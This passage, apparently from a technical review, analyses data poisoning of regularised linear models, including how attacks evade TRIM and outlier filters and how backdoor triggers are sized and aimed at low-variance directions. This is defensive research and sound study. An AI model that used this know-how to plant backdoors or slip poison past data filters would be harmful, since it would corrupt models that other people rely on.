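The defender could also train a simple classifier on the trusted examples alone. Five hundred trusted images of 0s and 8s are enough for this, and poison in the other 5,000 images could not affect the classifier. The four settings in the experiments did not include this option, so it is unclear whether the defender gained anything by using the untrusted images under heavy poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledged that more specialised methods exist, such as data hypercleaning, which gives each training example its own weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on trusted data.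 They wanted to show how far a standard penalty could go without such methods.

### Attacks that the experiments did not cover

As in earlier experiments, the attacker's step-by-step search may have missed the most damaging poison, and freezing each batch before starting the next restricts the search further. The search may also work less well against a learned λ than against a fixed one, because every change in λ alters the attacker's optimisation problem. Part of the apparent benefit of a learned λ could then come from a weaker attack. To check this, one could hold the final λ fixed, optimise the poison against it for longer, and then let the defender retune.

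The L2 stability bound is too loose to fill this gap. For the digits at λ = 0.2, it allows a single replaced image to change a score by up to 1.6, and the attacker replaced at least 350 images in every attack. The evidence for a learned λ therefore comes from experiments, mainly with balanced, two-class image data. The same team's neural-network experiments gave similar results.

All these attacks were also indiscriminate, so the results don't show whether the method works against targeted attacks. An indiscriminate attack raises the loss that the defender measures on the trusted set, but a targeted attack may barely change it, leaving the defender no reason to raise λ.

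Backdoors make λ harder to choose. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that, on two standard sets of small colour images, a stronger penalty made a backdoor less effective but always reduced performance on the test set. If the trusted images do not contain the trigger, the defender sees the loss of accuracy but not the protection, so tuning on them would favour a smaller λ. To measure the protection, the defender would need trusted images with the trigger added, which requires knowing or guessing what it looks like.

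## Extreme outliers, robust losses and data filters

The L2 stability bound assumes that the slope of the loss is limited. The slope of the squared loss has no limit, so one extreme training point can move the weights arbitrarily far under either an L1 or an L2 penalty.

### One extreme point under the squared loss

In the earlier one-feature model, the ridge weight is a/(1 + λ) and a positive lasso weight is a − λ, where a is the average product of the feature and the label. In regression, the label is a number, usually called the response.

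Suppose the attacker raises the response of one training point at x = 1 by Δ. This raises a by Δ/n, so the ridge weight rises by Δ/(n(1 + λ)) and a lasso weight that is already nonzero rises by Δ/n. With n = 100 and λ = 0.1, raising the weight by 1 takes Δ = 110 against ridge and Δ = 100 against lasso. Raising λ to 10 increases the Δ required against ridge to 1,100, but the attacker can submit that value just as easily if the feasible domain sets no limit on responses. For a lasso weight that is already nonzero, the required Δ doesn't depend on λ.

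A point with an extreme feature value, which statisticians call a leverage point, does even more damage. Suppose 100 clean points give a ridge weight of 0.5 and a lasso weight of 0.45, and the attacker adds one point with x = 100 and a response of −500. Both weights fall to about −4.9. The new point supplies almost all the curvature in the objective, so the fitted line passes close to it and the penalty has little effect.

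### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a learning method is the smallest fraction of training points that an attacker must replace to make the weights arbitrarily large. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, proved that the lasso's breakdown point is 1/n for any value of λ, which means that replacing a single point is enough. This is the lowest possible breakdown point. Their theorem covers only L1 penalties, but ridge has the same breakdown point because Δ/(n(1 + λ)) also grows without limit as Δ increases.

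Alfons and colleagues proved that replacing the squared loss with any other symmetric convex loss that is zero only when the error is zero leaves the lasso's breakdown point at 1/n. This includes the absolute error |f(x) − y|, whose slope is never larger than 1. Because of this bound, an extreme response influences the fit no more than a moderate one, but an extreme feature value still has more influence than a moderate one.

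For example, suppose λ = 0.1 and an attacker replaces one of 100 training points with a point at x = 200. Its pull on the weight is 200/100 = 2. The other 99 points can pull back with at most 1 in total, and the L1 penalty adds 0.1, so the fitted line passes exactly through the attacker's point. The attacker can therefore give the weight any value c by setting the response to 200c.

An L2 penalty does better here because its slope, λw, grows with the weight. At λ = 0.1, the same point cannot push the weight beyond 30, whatever its response. To push the weight further, the attacker would need a larger feature value. With the absolute error and a limit on the features, an L2 penalty therefore keeps the weights finite, while an L1 penalty may not.

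### What the loss does and what the penalty does

The loss and the feasible domain limit each training point's pull on the weights. The penalty determines how far the weights move in response to the points' combined pull.

The Huber loss, a standard robust loss, equals ½r² when the size of the error r is at most a threshold c, and grows linearly beyond it, so its slope never exceeds c. The table shows how far the weight moves when the attacker raises one of 100 responses at x = 1 by Δ, with λ = 0.1 and c = 1. These values hold if the model fitted this point exactly before the attack and all other errors stay below 1.

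| Δ | Ridge, squared loss | Lasso, squared loss | Ridge, Huber loss | Lasso, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

Almost all the protection against a single extreme response comes from the loss. The choice of penalty matters more when many poisoned points together pull the fit along a direction in which the clean data vary little. An L2 penalty, unlike an L1 penalty, adds curvature in that direction, and the general stability bound applies with L = c.

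The Huber loss also makes the lasso's threshold harder to cross. In the earlier spam-filter example, the attacker needed 30 messages to push an unused word to the threshold. If labels could take any value, a single message with a label above 30 would bring the word into the model under the squared loss, but the attacker would still need about 30 messages under the Huber loss with c = 1.

Neither the Huber loss nor the absolute error protects against leverage points, so Alfons and colleagues combined the L1 penalty with trimming. Their method, sparse least trimmed squares, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the h best-fitting points and the penalty, and ignores the other n − h points. Its breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, or about 25% if h is three quarters of n, and does not depend on the number of features.

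Suppose the attacker corrupts at most n − h points, and every clean response is at most M in absolute value. At least h clean points remain, so a model with all weights at zero has an average loss of at most ½M² on the h points it fits best. The trained model's loss plus penalty can be no higher, so the penalty alone cannot exceed ½M². In the notation used here, this limits ‖w‖₁ to M²/(2λ) for an L1 penalty and ‖w‖ to M/√λ for an L2 penalty. If the attacker corrupts one more point, any choice of h points must include a corrupted one, and the limit fails.

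Trimming therefore needs a penalty to guarantee finite weights regardless of the number of features. But the guarantee is weak. With M = 1 and λ = 0.01, it allows ‖w‖₁ to reach 50, which could make the model useless.

Trimming also makes training harder, because the objective is no longer convex. Alfons and colleagues start from 500 random sets of three points. They fit a lasso to each set, keep the h points with the smallest errors, refit, and repeat. They run only the ten most promising candidates to convergence. Small starting sets are more likely to avoid outliers. If a quarter of the data is bad, about 42% of three-point sets are clean.

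*Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* describes the MM-lasso, which combines an L1 penalty with a loss that levels off for large errors, so a point with a large enough error has no influence on the fit. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) studies trimming with two penalty terms. This method reduces to sparse least trimmed squares when one term has zero strength.

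### Attacks on regression within the normal range

An attacker doesn't need extreme values to ruin a regression model. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues scaled every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and kept the poison within the same range. They used three datasets to predict patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each and used a third for training. They set λ by cross-validation and tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20%.

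They started from the attack that Xiao and colleagues had used on the malware detector, which moves the features of each poisoned point but keeps its label fixed. In regression the attacker can also adjust the response continuously, and this made the attack much stronger. For the lasso on house prices at 20% poison, the original attack produced a mean squared error of 0.054 on test data, while the best new attack produced 0.369. Under the new attack, the model did worse than always guessing 0.5, which would give an error of at most 0.25.

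Poisoning did less damage on the loan data, where the best optimised attack raised the lasso's error to only 0.038. A straight line fitted the clean loan data poorly, and Jagielski and colleagues suggested that poisoned points have less effect when the clean points are widely scattered around the line.

They trained unpenalised regression, ridge, the lasso and the elastic net, but gave detailed results only for ridge and the lasso. The clearest comparison is the change in predicted warfarin doses at 20% poison:

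| Patients, ordered by size of change | Change under ridge | Change under the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 32% | 37% |
| 25th percentile | 88% | 93% |
| Median | 151% | 139% |
| 75th percentile | 274% | 224% |
| 90th percentile | 460% | 359% |

The largest changes were smaller with the lasso, but neither model would be safe to use. The comparison doesn't show which penalty is better, because each model had its own λ and the attacker optimised the poison separately for each.

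A much faster attack was often nearly as harmful as the optimised ones, and against the lasso on the loan data it beat the best of them by 11%. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to whichever end of its range is further from the model's prediction. On the house price data it took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took more than five minutes.

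### The TRIM defence

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which works with any of the penalties:

1. Fit the penalised model to all the data.
2. Keep the n points with the smallest errors, where n is the number of clean points.
3. Refit the model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

With an L1 penalty, TRIM has the same objective as sparse least trimmed squares. The main difference is that TRIM starts from the full dataset instead of many small samples.

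TRIM kept the median increase in error for ridge and the lasso to 6.1% across all attacks and datasets, but one attack in five still raised the error by more than 27.2%. At 12% poison the error was never more than 1.46 times that of the clean model, but at 20% it reached 2.39 times on one dataset. These figures correct an earlier version of the paper, in which a programming bug made TRIM look better. Huber regression often did worse than no defence, because the poisoned points resembled clean ones rather than outliers.

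TRIM has a guarantee that holds for any attack. If the attacker adds αn points to n clean ones, then on some set of (1 − α)n clean points, the mean squared error of TRIM's model is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training objective of the clean model. For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. The guarantee does not cover the other fifth of the clean points, on which the model may be badly wrong. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible subset, which the three steps above may fail to do. Because the training objective includes the penalty, a large penalty term also weakens the guarantee.

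### Poison that stays close to the clean data

TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger errors than clean ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that avoids large errors. Their attacker chooses the poisoned points to maximise

s × (error on clean data) − (1 − s) × (risk of detection),

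where s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and smaller values give stealthier attacks.

The measure of detection risk uses two lines, made by shifting the regression line fitted to clean data up and down by one standard deviation of the clean errors. The risk is the poisoned points' mean squared distance from one shifted line multiplied by their mean squared distance from the other, so it is low when the points lie near either line. If the clean errors are normally distributed, about a third of clean points lie more than one standard deviation from the original line, so the size of a stealthy point's error does not reveal that it is poisoned.

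Each such point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control enough points when training data come from networked sensors. Many sensors share the same design and security flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort.

They attacked ridge regression on four datasets and tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes points whose loss gradients are unusual. Against the stealthiest attacks, at s = 0.1, most of these defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. Even at s = 1, some defences helped only while the poisoning fraction was below about 15%. The attacker did not know which defence the learner would use, so an attack aimed at a specific defence could do more harm.

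TRIM fails because it measures errors against a model that is already poisoned. With enough poison, the fitted line moves so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones, and TRIM discards the clean points. In an artificial example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. This does not contradict the breakdown result for trimming, which guarantees finite weights but not accurate predictions.

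Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed the defence BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression. The regression gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and the defence rejects points whose responses lie too far from the mean relative to that variance. Poisoned points that do not fit the clean pattern increase the estimated noise, which widens the accepted range and makes BayesClean less likely to discard clean points. Unlike TRIM, BayesClean does not require the number of poisoned points.

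BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning fractions and better than most of them above 20% to 30%. It is also related to the L2 penalty, because a Bayesian regression with a normal prior on the weights has posterior mean weights equal to the ridge weights. BayesClean estimates the penalty strength from the data, including the poison. The study shows that defences can fail when combined with an L2 penalty, but it did not test the lasso or compare fixed values of λ, so it does not show which penalty works better with them.

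### Outlier filters for classifiers

A defender can also remove suspicious points before training a classifier. The filter then imposes a feasible domain on the attacker, since poison outside its limits never reaches the learner. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much damage any attack could do within such limits.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the calculation for a support vector machine with an L2 penalty. If the attacker adds ε poisoned points for every clean one, the average loss on the clean training data cannot exceed the minimum over w of

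average clean loss + ε × (largest loss of any permitted point) + (1 + ε)·½λ‖w‖².

The bound holds because training minimises the loss on clean and poisoned points together, and no poisoned point can have a higher loss than the worst point the filter permits. It also limits errors, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. The bound assumes that the filter keeps all the clean points and that the poison does not shift the filter's limits.

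Every term containing λ is positive, so increasing λ can only raise the bound. A penalty instead helps by keeping the loss on new data close to the loss on the training data.

The 2017 calculation used two filters. A distance filter removes points far from the average of their class. A slab filter measures position only along the line between the two class averages and removes points too far along it. According to Koh and colleagues' summary, these filters provably protect a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, and to a lesser extent one of dogs and fish, when the attacker adds little poison. The method could not certify classifiers trained on the Enron spam emails or on IMDB film reviews.

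In 2018, Koh and colleagues confirmed that both text classifiers were vulnerable. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. These results held against each of five filters, which were all set to remove 5% of the points in each class. The attacks concentrated the poison in a few places, so each poisoned point had close neighbours and appeared normal under several of the filters. For a support vector machine or a logistic classifier, even copies of just two points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied attack could, provided that the permitted region for each class is convex.

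### How a stronger L2 penalty can increase the damage

Koh and colleagues then varied the penalty on the Enron data. The attacker prepared the poison for λ = 0.09, the best value on clean data, and the defender trained with values from 0.009 to 0.9.

With the distance filter in place, test error generally rose as λ increased. The filter depends only on where the points lie, so it removed the same points at every λ, and the extra errors came from the weights learned afterwards. The size of the effect varied between attacks. At λ = 0.009, one attack produced a test error below 10%, compared with about 18% or more at λ = 0.09. Another attack still produced 22% at λ = 0.009.

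Increasing λ could make a filter that removes high-loss points more effective, because the learned weights changed and some poisoned points that had passed at λ = 0.09 now had a suspiciously high loss. However, one attack that had kept its points' losses well below the filter's limit at first became more damaging as λ rose.

Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not reduce the damage from their attacks, so they concluded that the attacks do not work by making the model overfit. Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean points less well.

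Suppose, for example, that a support vector machine without an offset has two features. Clean points have the value 1 or −1 on the main feature, matching their label, and 0 on the spare feature. The attacker's points make up 3% of the training set and all lie at (40, 10) with the label −1.

| λ | Weight on the main feature | Weight on the spare feature | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
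| 0.01 | 1 | −4.1 | None |
| 1 | 0.034 | −0.23 | None |
| 10 | −0.018 | −0.029 | All |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty is weak enough for the learner to put a large weight on the spare feature. That weight fits the planted points without affecting the clean ones, and once the planted points fit, the hinge loss gives them no further influence. At λ = 10, the penalty on such a large weight is too high. The learner instead lowers the weight on the main feature, which reduces the loss on the planted points at a smaller penalty because their value on that feature is four times as large as on the spare one. The main feature's weight ends up negative, and the classifier gets every clean point wrong.

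With the small penalty, the spare feature has a weight of −4.1, which does no harm to ordinary inputs but determines the label of any input with a large value for that feature. A targeted attacker would use this kind of low-curvature direction, which the L2 penalty suppresses. A smaller λ can therefore reduce the damage from an indiscriminate attack while leaving the model more open to a targeted one.

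The Enron result appears to conflict with the image experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in which a larger λ reduced the damage. The image attacker re-optimised the poison for each penalty setting, controlled up to 35% of the data and had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The Enron attacker prepared the poison for one value of λ, added only 3%, and could use large word counts as long as the points passed the filter. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. A defender with trusted validation data doesn't have to know which case applies, because they can choose the λ with the lowest validation loss, whether it is smaller or larger.

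### Which datasets resist poisoning

Some datasets resist indiscriminate poisoning even without a filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines, adding 3% poison each time. The attacks usually did similar damage to a given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets:

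| Dataset | Rise in test error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, or 6s and 9s | Less than 4 |
| Dogs and fish | About 9 |
| Enron spam | More than 30 |

Accuracy on clean data did not predict these differences. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of points closest to the decision boundary from the Enron data, which makes the clean task easier, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points.

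A linear learner can provably resist even the best possible attack if the classes are far apart, the points within each class vary little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. The distance, spread and size are all measured along the direction that the classifier uses to separate the classes.

The two-feature example shows why the feasible domain matters. The planted points make up 3% of the data, so they can outweigh the other 97% on the main feature only if they lie more than 97/3, or about 32, times as far out. They lie 40 times as far out, and a large λ reverses the classifier. If the feasible domain stopped at 30 times, no value of λ would make the classifier misclassify the clean points.

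Real datasets differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the feasible domain. Changing the filter on a single dataset isolates it better. When Koh and colleagues attacked the classifier of 1s and 7s with 1% poison, the test error stayed close to its clean value of 0.7% if the defences included the slab filter, but reached 4% if they did not.

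## Backdoors: when a penalty weakens the trigger and when it does not

An indiscriminate attacker has to outweigh the clean data, but a backdoor attacker does not, because clean points rarely contain the trigger. The poisoned points all carry the same trigger and the same label, so they pull the model in one direction, and the clean points do little to oppose them. The model can therefore learn the backdoor without misclassifying any more clean points.

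A backdoor trigger might turn on a white corner pixel that is black in every clean digit image. This is an extreme case of the low-curvature directions described earlier. The clean images add no curvature along that pixel's weight, so in squared-loss regression without a penalty, a single poisoned image is enough to determine the weight.

### How many copies a backdoor needs

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* derives the effect of a backdoor in kernel ridge regression, which combines the squared loss with an L2 penalty. The model compares an input x with every training point and predicts

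f(x) = Σ qᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the coefficients qᵢ. At the solution, each coefficient equals the error that remains at that training point, divided by nλ:

qᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(nλ).

Suppose the attacker plants m nearly identical points with the label 1, in a place where the clean points have no influence. The planted points then share one coefficient q, and the prediction there is mκq, where κ is the kernel value of a planted point with itself. Putting this into the equation gives q = 1/(nλ + κm). The m points together raise the score of a triggered input by

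k₀ · m/(nλ + κm),

where k₀ is the kernel value between the triggered input and a planted point.

With few copies, the effect grows in proportion to m. With many, it levels off at k₀/κ. It reaches half that maximum when m = nλ/κ, or in other words when the poisoning fraction equals λ/κ. For a training set of 50,000 points and κ = 1, the law gives these shares of the maximum effect:

| Planted copies | Poisoning fraction | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
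|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 99% | 91% |

If λ is ten times larger, the attacker must plant ten times as many copies for the same effect. At λ = 0.001, 50 copies achieve half the maximum effect, and at λ = 0.01 it takes 500. A larger λ protects well against an attacker who can plant only a few points, but hardly at all against one who controls 10% of the data.

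The law depends on clean points having no influence near the trigger. If 50 clean points with the label −1 lay in the same place as 50 poisoned ones, the two groups would cancel exactly at any λ. A trigger therefore has to move the poisoned points away from similar clean ones, which a very faint trigger may not do.

A penalty can also make a backdoor harder to find. A trigger adds curvature to the loss along its own direction, so one way to look for a backdoor is to measure how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves that the main part of this added curvature is proportional to the square of the backdoor's effect. A penalty that halves the effect therefore cuts that part to a quarter, although it may also reduce the background curvature it has to stand out from. With a Gaussian kernel, the added curvature can be small even when the backdoor works fully,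 if triggered inputs lie very close to the planted points.

### Backdoor learning curves

Experiments on real images support the idea that a stronger L2 penalty slows the learning of a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained classifiers to minimise

clean loss + β × loss on the poisoned points + λΩ(w),

and raised β gradually from 0, where the poison has no effect, to 1, where it counts fully. At each step they measured the loss on test images that carried the trigger. The faster this loss falls, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor. The slope of the curve at β = 0 is the summed influence of the poisoned points on the triggered test images, in the sense of Koh and Liang's influence functions.

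The experiments covered linear support vector machines, logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Each classifier was trained to separate two classes using 1,500 images and tested on 500. The attacker usually altered 10% of the training images.

| Images | Input to the classifier | Standard trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 3×3 patch | 6×6 patch |
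| Small colour photographs | Features from a pretrained network | 8×8 patch | 16×16 patch |
| Larger photographs | Features from a pretrained network | Faint pattern over the whole image | More visible pattern |

The attack swapped the two classes and used a different trigger for each. A linear model cannot learn to swap classes with one trigger, because the trigger shifts every score by the same amount in the same direction.

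For the linear classifiers, Cinà and colleagues tried ten values of λ from 0.0001 to 100, and went down to 0.00001 for the larger photographs. For the Gaussian kernel, they combined ten values of λ from 0.1 to 100 with five kernel widths. They do not say whether their loss is a sum or an average over the training points, so it is unclear how their values convert to the notation used here.

Classifiers with a small λ learned the backdoor quickly, while strongly regularised ones generally learned it slowly. When λ was small and the classifier was sufficiently flexible, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant even at 20% poison. Cinà and colleagues found a range of intermediate settings in which accuracy on clean images was still high but the trigger mostly failed. For the Gaussian kernel, the best settings combined a large λ with a wide kernel, which also makes the model less flexible.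 Retraining that classifier on poisoned data at every setting confirmed the pattern.

One sentence in the paper describes the linear classifiers in this favourable range as "low-regularized", which is probably a slip. The discussion of the learning curves, which covers logistic and ridge classifiers, links a smaller λ to faster backdoor learning, and the conclusion attributes robustness to simpler models. However, the captions of two later figures describe the support vector machines with the smaller λ as less complex, so the paper is not consistent about λ. The general finding that simpler models resist backdoors better is clear, but the individual λ values are less reliable.

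A larger or more visible trigger left fewer settings that were both accurate and robust. The L2 penalty explains part of this. Suppose the backdoor has to add 2 to the score of a triggered image, and the trigger turns s black pixels white. The penalty is smallest when each of those pixels gets a weight of 2/s, which adds 2λ/s in total. Going from a 3×3 to a 6×6 patch raises s from 9 to 36 and cuts this added penalty to a quarter. The linear classifiers' weight vectors generally grew longer as they learned the backdoor, which fits this account.

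Cinà and colleagues recommend regularising as strongly as possible while accepting a small loss of clean accuracy. They also suggest using the slope at β = 0 to choose λ, because this avoids retraining on poisoned data for every setting. But like tuning on triggered images, this requires knowing the trigger. A λ that stops a small patch may also fail to stop a larger one.

### A model in which a larger penalty helps the attacker

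Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found the opposite. A larger L2 penalty tended to make a backdoor more successful when about 1% of the training data was poisoned and the ratio of features to examples was like that of the standard handwritten-digit dataset.

One analysis of backdoor attacks uses ridge regression on random data. Every feature is an independent normal variable with variance 1, and half the labels are 1 and half −1, regardless of the features. The attacker selects points labelled −1 that make up a fraction ε of the training set, shifts each one by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and changes its label to 1. The attack succeeds on a new triggered input if the model gives that input a score above zero.

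If there are many more examples than features, the earlier one-feature calculation for ridge gives the weight along the trigger direction. The average product of feature and label is εα, because only the poisoned points contribute to it. The average squared feature is 1 + εα², because the trigger adds to the clean variance of 1. The weight is therefore εα/(1 + εα² + λ), and the trigger raises the score by

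εα²/(1 + εα² + λ).

The published formula gives a rise twice as large. This cannot be right, because with λ = 0 and a very strong trigger it predicts a score of nearly 2 for points labelled 1. The error is in the proof, which writes each poisoned label as the original label plus 2, then drops the original labels on the grounds that they balance out across the dataset. But every poisoned point was originally labelled −1, so those labels contribute −εα, and the correct total is 2εα − εα = εα. The published formula for the variance of the score does not have this error.

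The variance matters because the other weights are not exactly zero. Chance correlations in the training data make them slightly positive or negative, which adds noise to every score. With 784 features and 60,000 examples, as in the digit dataset, 1% poison and α = 5, the corrected formulas give:

| λ | Average rise in score | Standard deviation of the score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.121 | 95.0% |
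| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.061 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 97.6% |

The uncorrected average would give a success rate of 99.95% at λ = 0. The correction halves the average at every λ, so it lowers the success rates but does not reverse the trend.

A larger λ weakens the trigger in this model, but it weakens the noise more, so the trigger stands out more clearly. The trigger raises the variance along its own direction to 1.25, while the variance in every other direction stays at 1. Ridge shrinks weights least in the directions with the most variance. At λ = 1 it keeps 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the weight along the trigger and 50% of the weight in every other direction.

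This result depends heavily on the labels being unrelated to the clean features. A classifier trained on such data without poison does no better than chance, and it already gives the attacker's label to half of all triggered inputs. In a real task, a clean image from a class other than the attacker's target has a score well below zero, which the trigger has to overcome. The model has no such score, so it cannot show how a penalty changes the balance between the trigger and the image's clean features.

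The equal variances also matter because they make the trigger direction the one with the most variance in the whole dataset. A white square in the corner of a digit image is closer to the opposite case, because the clean pixels there hardly vary. Granziol and Flynn noted that the success rate does not always rise steadily with λ, though they saw a similar tendency for weight decay in a deep network.

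Their model also shows where the saturation law breaks down. With m = εn, the rise in score becomes

mα²/(n(1 + λ) + α²m).

This is the saturation law with κ = α², except that the clean variance of 1 is added to λ in the denominator. For n = 50,000, α = 5 and λ = 0.001, reaching half the maximum effect takes 2 copies under the original law but 2,002 under this formula. Increasing λ tenfold raises the 2 to 20 but the 2,002 only to 2,020. The penalty therefore has a large effect on a trigger only if λ is large compared with the clean variance along the trigger's direction.

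### Trigger strength and direction

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more realistic model. The two classes have different centres, so the features carry real information about the labels, and the variance of the clean data can differ between directions. The trigger can also have different strengths in training and in use. For example, an attacker may edit training images freely but later have to rely on a small sticker on a real road sign.

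For a fixed trigger in use, making the training trigger stronger provably helps the attack only up to a point. In the simpler model, the weight along the trigger direction is εα/(1 + εα² + λ), which rises with the training trigger's strength α, peaks at α = √((1 + λ)/ε), and then falls. A very strong training trigger needs only a small weight to give the poisoned points the right score, so the weaker trigger in use has little effect on the score. With the logistic loss, the weight eventually shrinks at least as fast as (log α)/α.

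For L2-penalised regression with the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derived an exact formula. Let M be the squared distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class centre. Let v be the clean variance along the line joining the centres, and s² the clean variance along the trigger direction. Assume that the trigger is perpendicular to that line, that both are principal axes of the clean data, and that there are far more examples than features. The weight along the trigger is then

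εQα/(AB + εPα²),

with

- A = λ + v + M
- B = λ + s²
- P = λ + v + (1 − ε)M
- Q = λ + v + 2(1 − ε)M.

λ appears in all four terms. In A, P and Q it has to compete with the variance and separation of the classes, which are usually much larger. In B it competes only with s², so the penalty acts mainly through B. If there are fewer examples per feature, λ/τ replaces λ, where τ is a number below 1 that the formula for the data determines, and the weights also contain more noise.

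In one example, M = 4 and v = 1, which allow a clean accuracy of up to 97.7%, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training set. The trigger has the same strength in training and in use.

| Clean variance along the trigger | Trigger strength | λ | Rise in score from the trigger | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.93 | 66% | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 7% | 97.7% |
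| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.78 | 53% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 50% | 96.3% |

Along the low-variance direction, the larger λ nearly eliminates the backdoor and slightly improves clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues found this kind of favourable setting in their experiments. The attacker can respond by tripling the strength of the training trigger to about 1.5, where its effect now peaks, but if the trigger used at test time stays at 0.5, the success rate rises only to about 12%.

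Along the direction with ordinary variance, the same change in λ makes almost no difference. To achieve this, the attacker needs a trigger eight times as strong, which people or filters are more likely to notice. Raising λ to 1, however, reduces the success rate in this direction to 32%. This trend is the reverse of the one in Granziol and Flynn's model because the classes now differ in a real way. The total variance is 5 along the line between the class centres and 1.8 along the trigger, so ridge preserves more of the genuine evidence than of the trigger. If the classes overlapped so much that the features barely predicted the label, the noise effect in the earlier model could dominate again.

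Flynn and colleagues also proved that, for the squared loss, the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least, which agrees with the earlier analysis of low-curvature directions. The trigger's weight depends on its direction through 1/(λ + s²). At λ = 0.001, this quantity is 91 times as large for s² = 0.01 as for s² = 1, but at λ = 0.1 it is only 10 times as large. A larger penalty therefore removes much of the attacker's benefit from choosing the best direction.

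Experiments compared the theory with logistic regression on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 5% of the training images poisoned. As predicted, the backdoor's success rate peaked at a moderate training trigger strength, and triggers in low-variance directions were the most damaging. Accuracy on clean images rose as the training trigger became stronger, because the model could fit the poisoned images with less disturbance to its other weights. A defender who monitors only clean accuracy would therefore see a stronger trigger as an improvement. The theory assumes normally distributed data, but the same three patterns appeared in a deep network.

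### Small and spread-out triggers under an L1 penalty

None of these four studies tested an L1 penalty, so we can compare it with L2 only by calculation. Suppose a digit classifier uses the squared loss, and the trigger brightens s pixels that are always black in clean images, each by an amount d. Each poisoned image has a score of −1 without the trigger and is labelled 1, and only the weights on the trigger pixels can change. The backdoor works if the trigger raises the score by more than 1.

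At that point the remaining error on each poisoned image is 1, so the pull on each trigger pixel is εd. An L2 penalty balances this pull with λ times the pixel's weight, which has to be 1/(sd) for the pixels together to add 1. An L1 penalty balances it with λ alone. The poisoning fraction that the attacker needs is therefore

λ/(sd²) under L2, and λ/d under L1.

The L2 result is the saturation law again, with κ = sd². With λ = 0.001 for both penalties, the attacker has to poison more than these fractions of the training set:

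| Trigger | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| One white pixel | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3×3 white patch | 0.011% | 0.1% |
| 6×6 white patch | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 100 border pixels at one-tenth brightness | 0.1% | 1% |

Under L2, a larger white patch makes the attack easier, as in the experiments of Cinà and colleagues. Under L1, patch size makes no difference, because sharing a weight among several pixels does not lower the sum of absolute weights. L1 protects best against faint patterns spread over many pixels, since the loss gradient for each pixel's weight may never reach λ. For the elastic net, the required fraction of poisoned points is the average of the L1 and L2 values, weighted by ρ and 1 − ρ.

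The table does not show that L1 is the better defence, because a λ of 0.001 can be mild for one penalty and harsh for the other, depending on the clean data. A fair comparison would choose each λ to give the same clean accuracy. An L1 penalty strong enough to block a faint pattern might also remove useful pixels. The calculation also assumes that clean images never use the trigger pixels, which is reasonable for the border of a digit image but not for a photograph.

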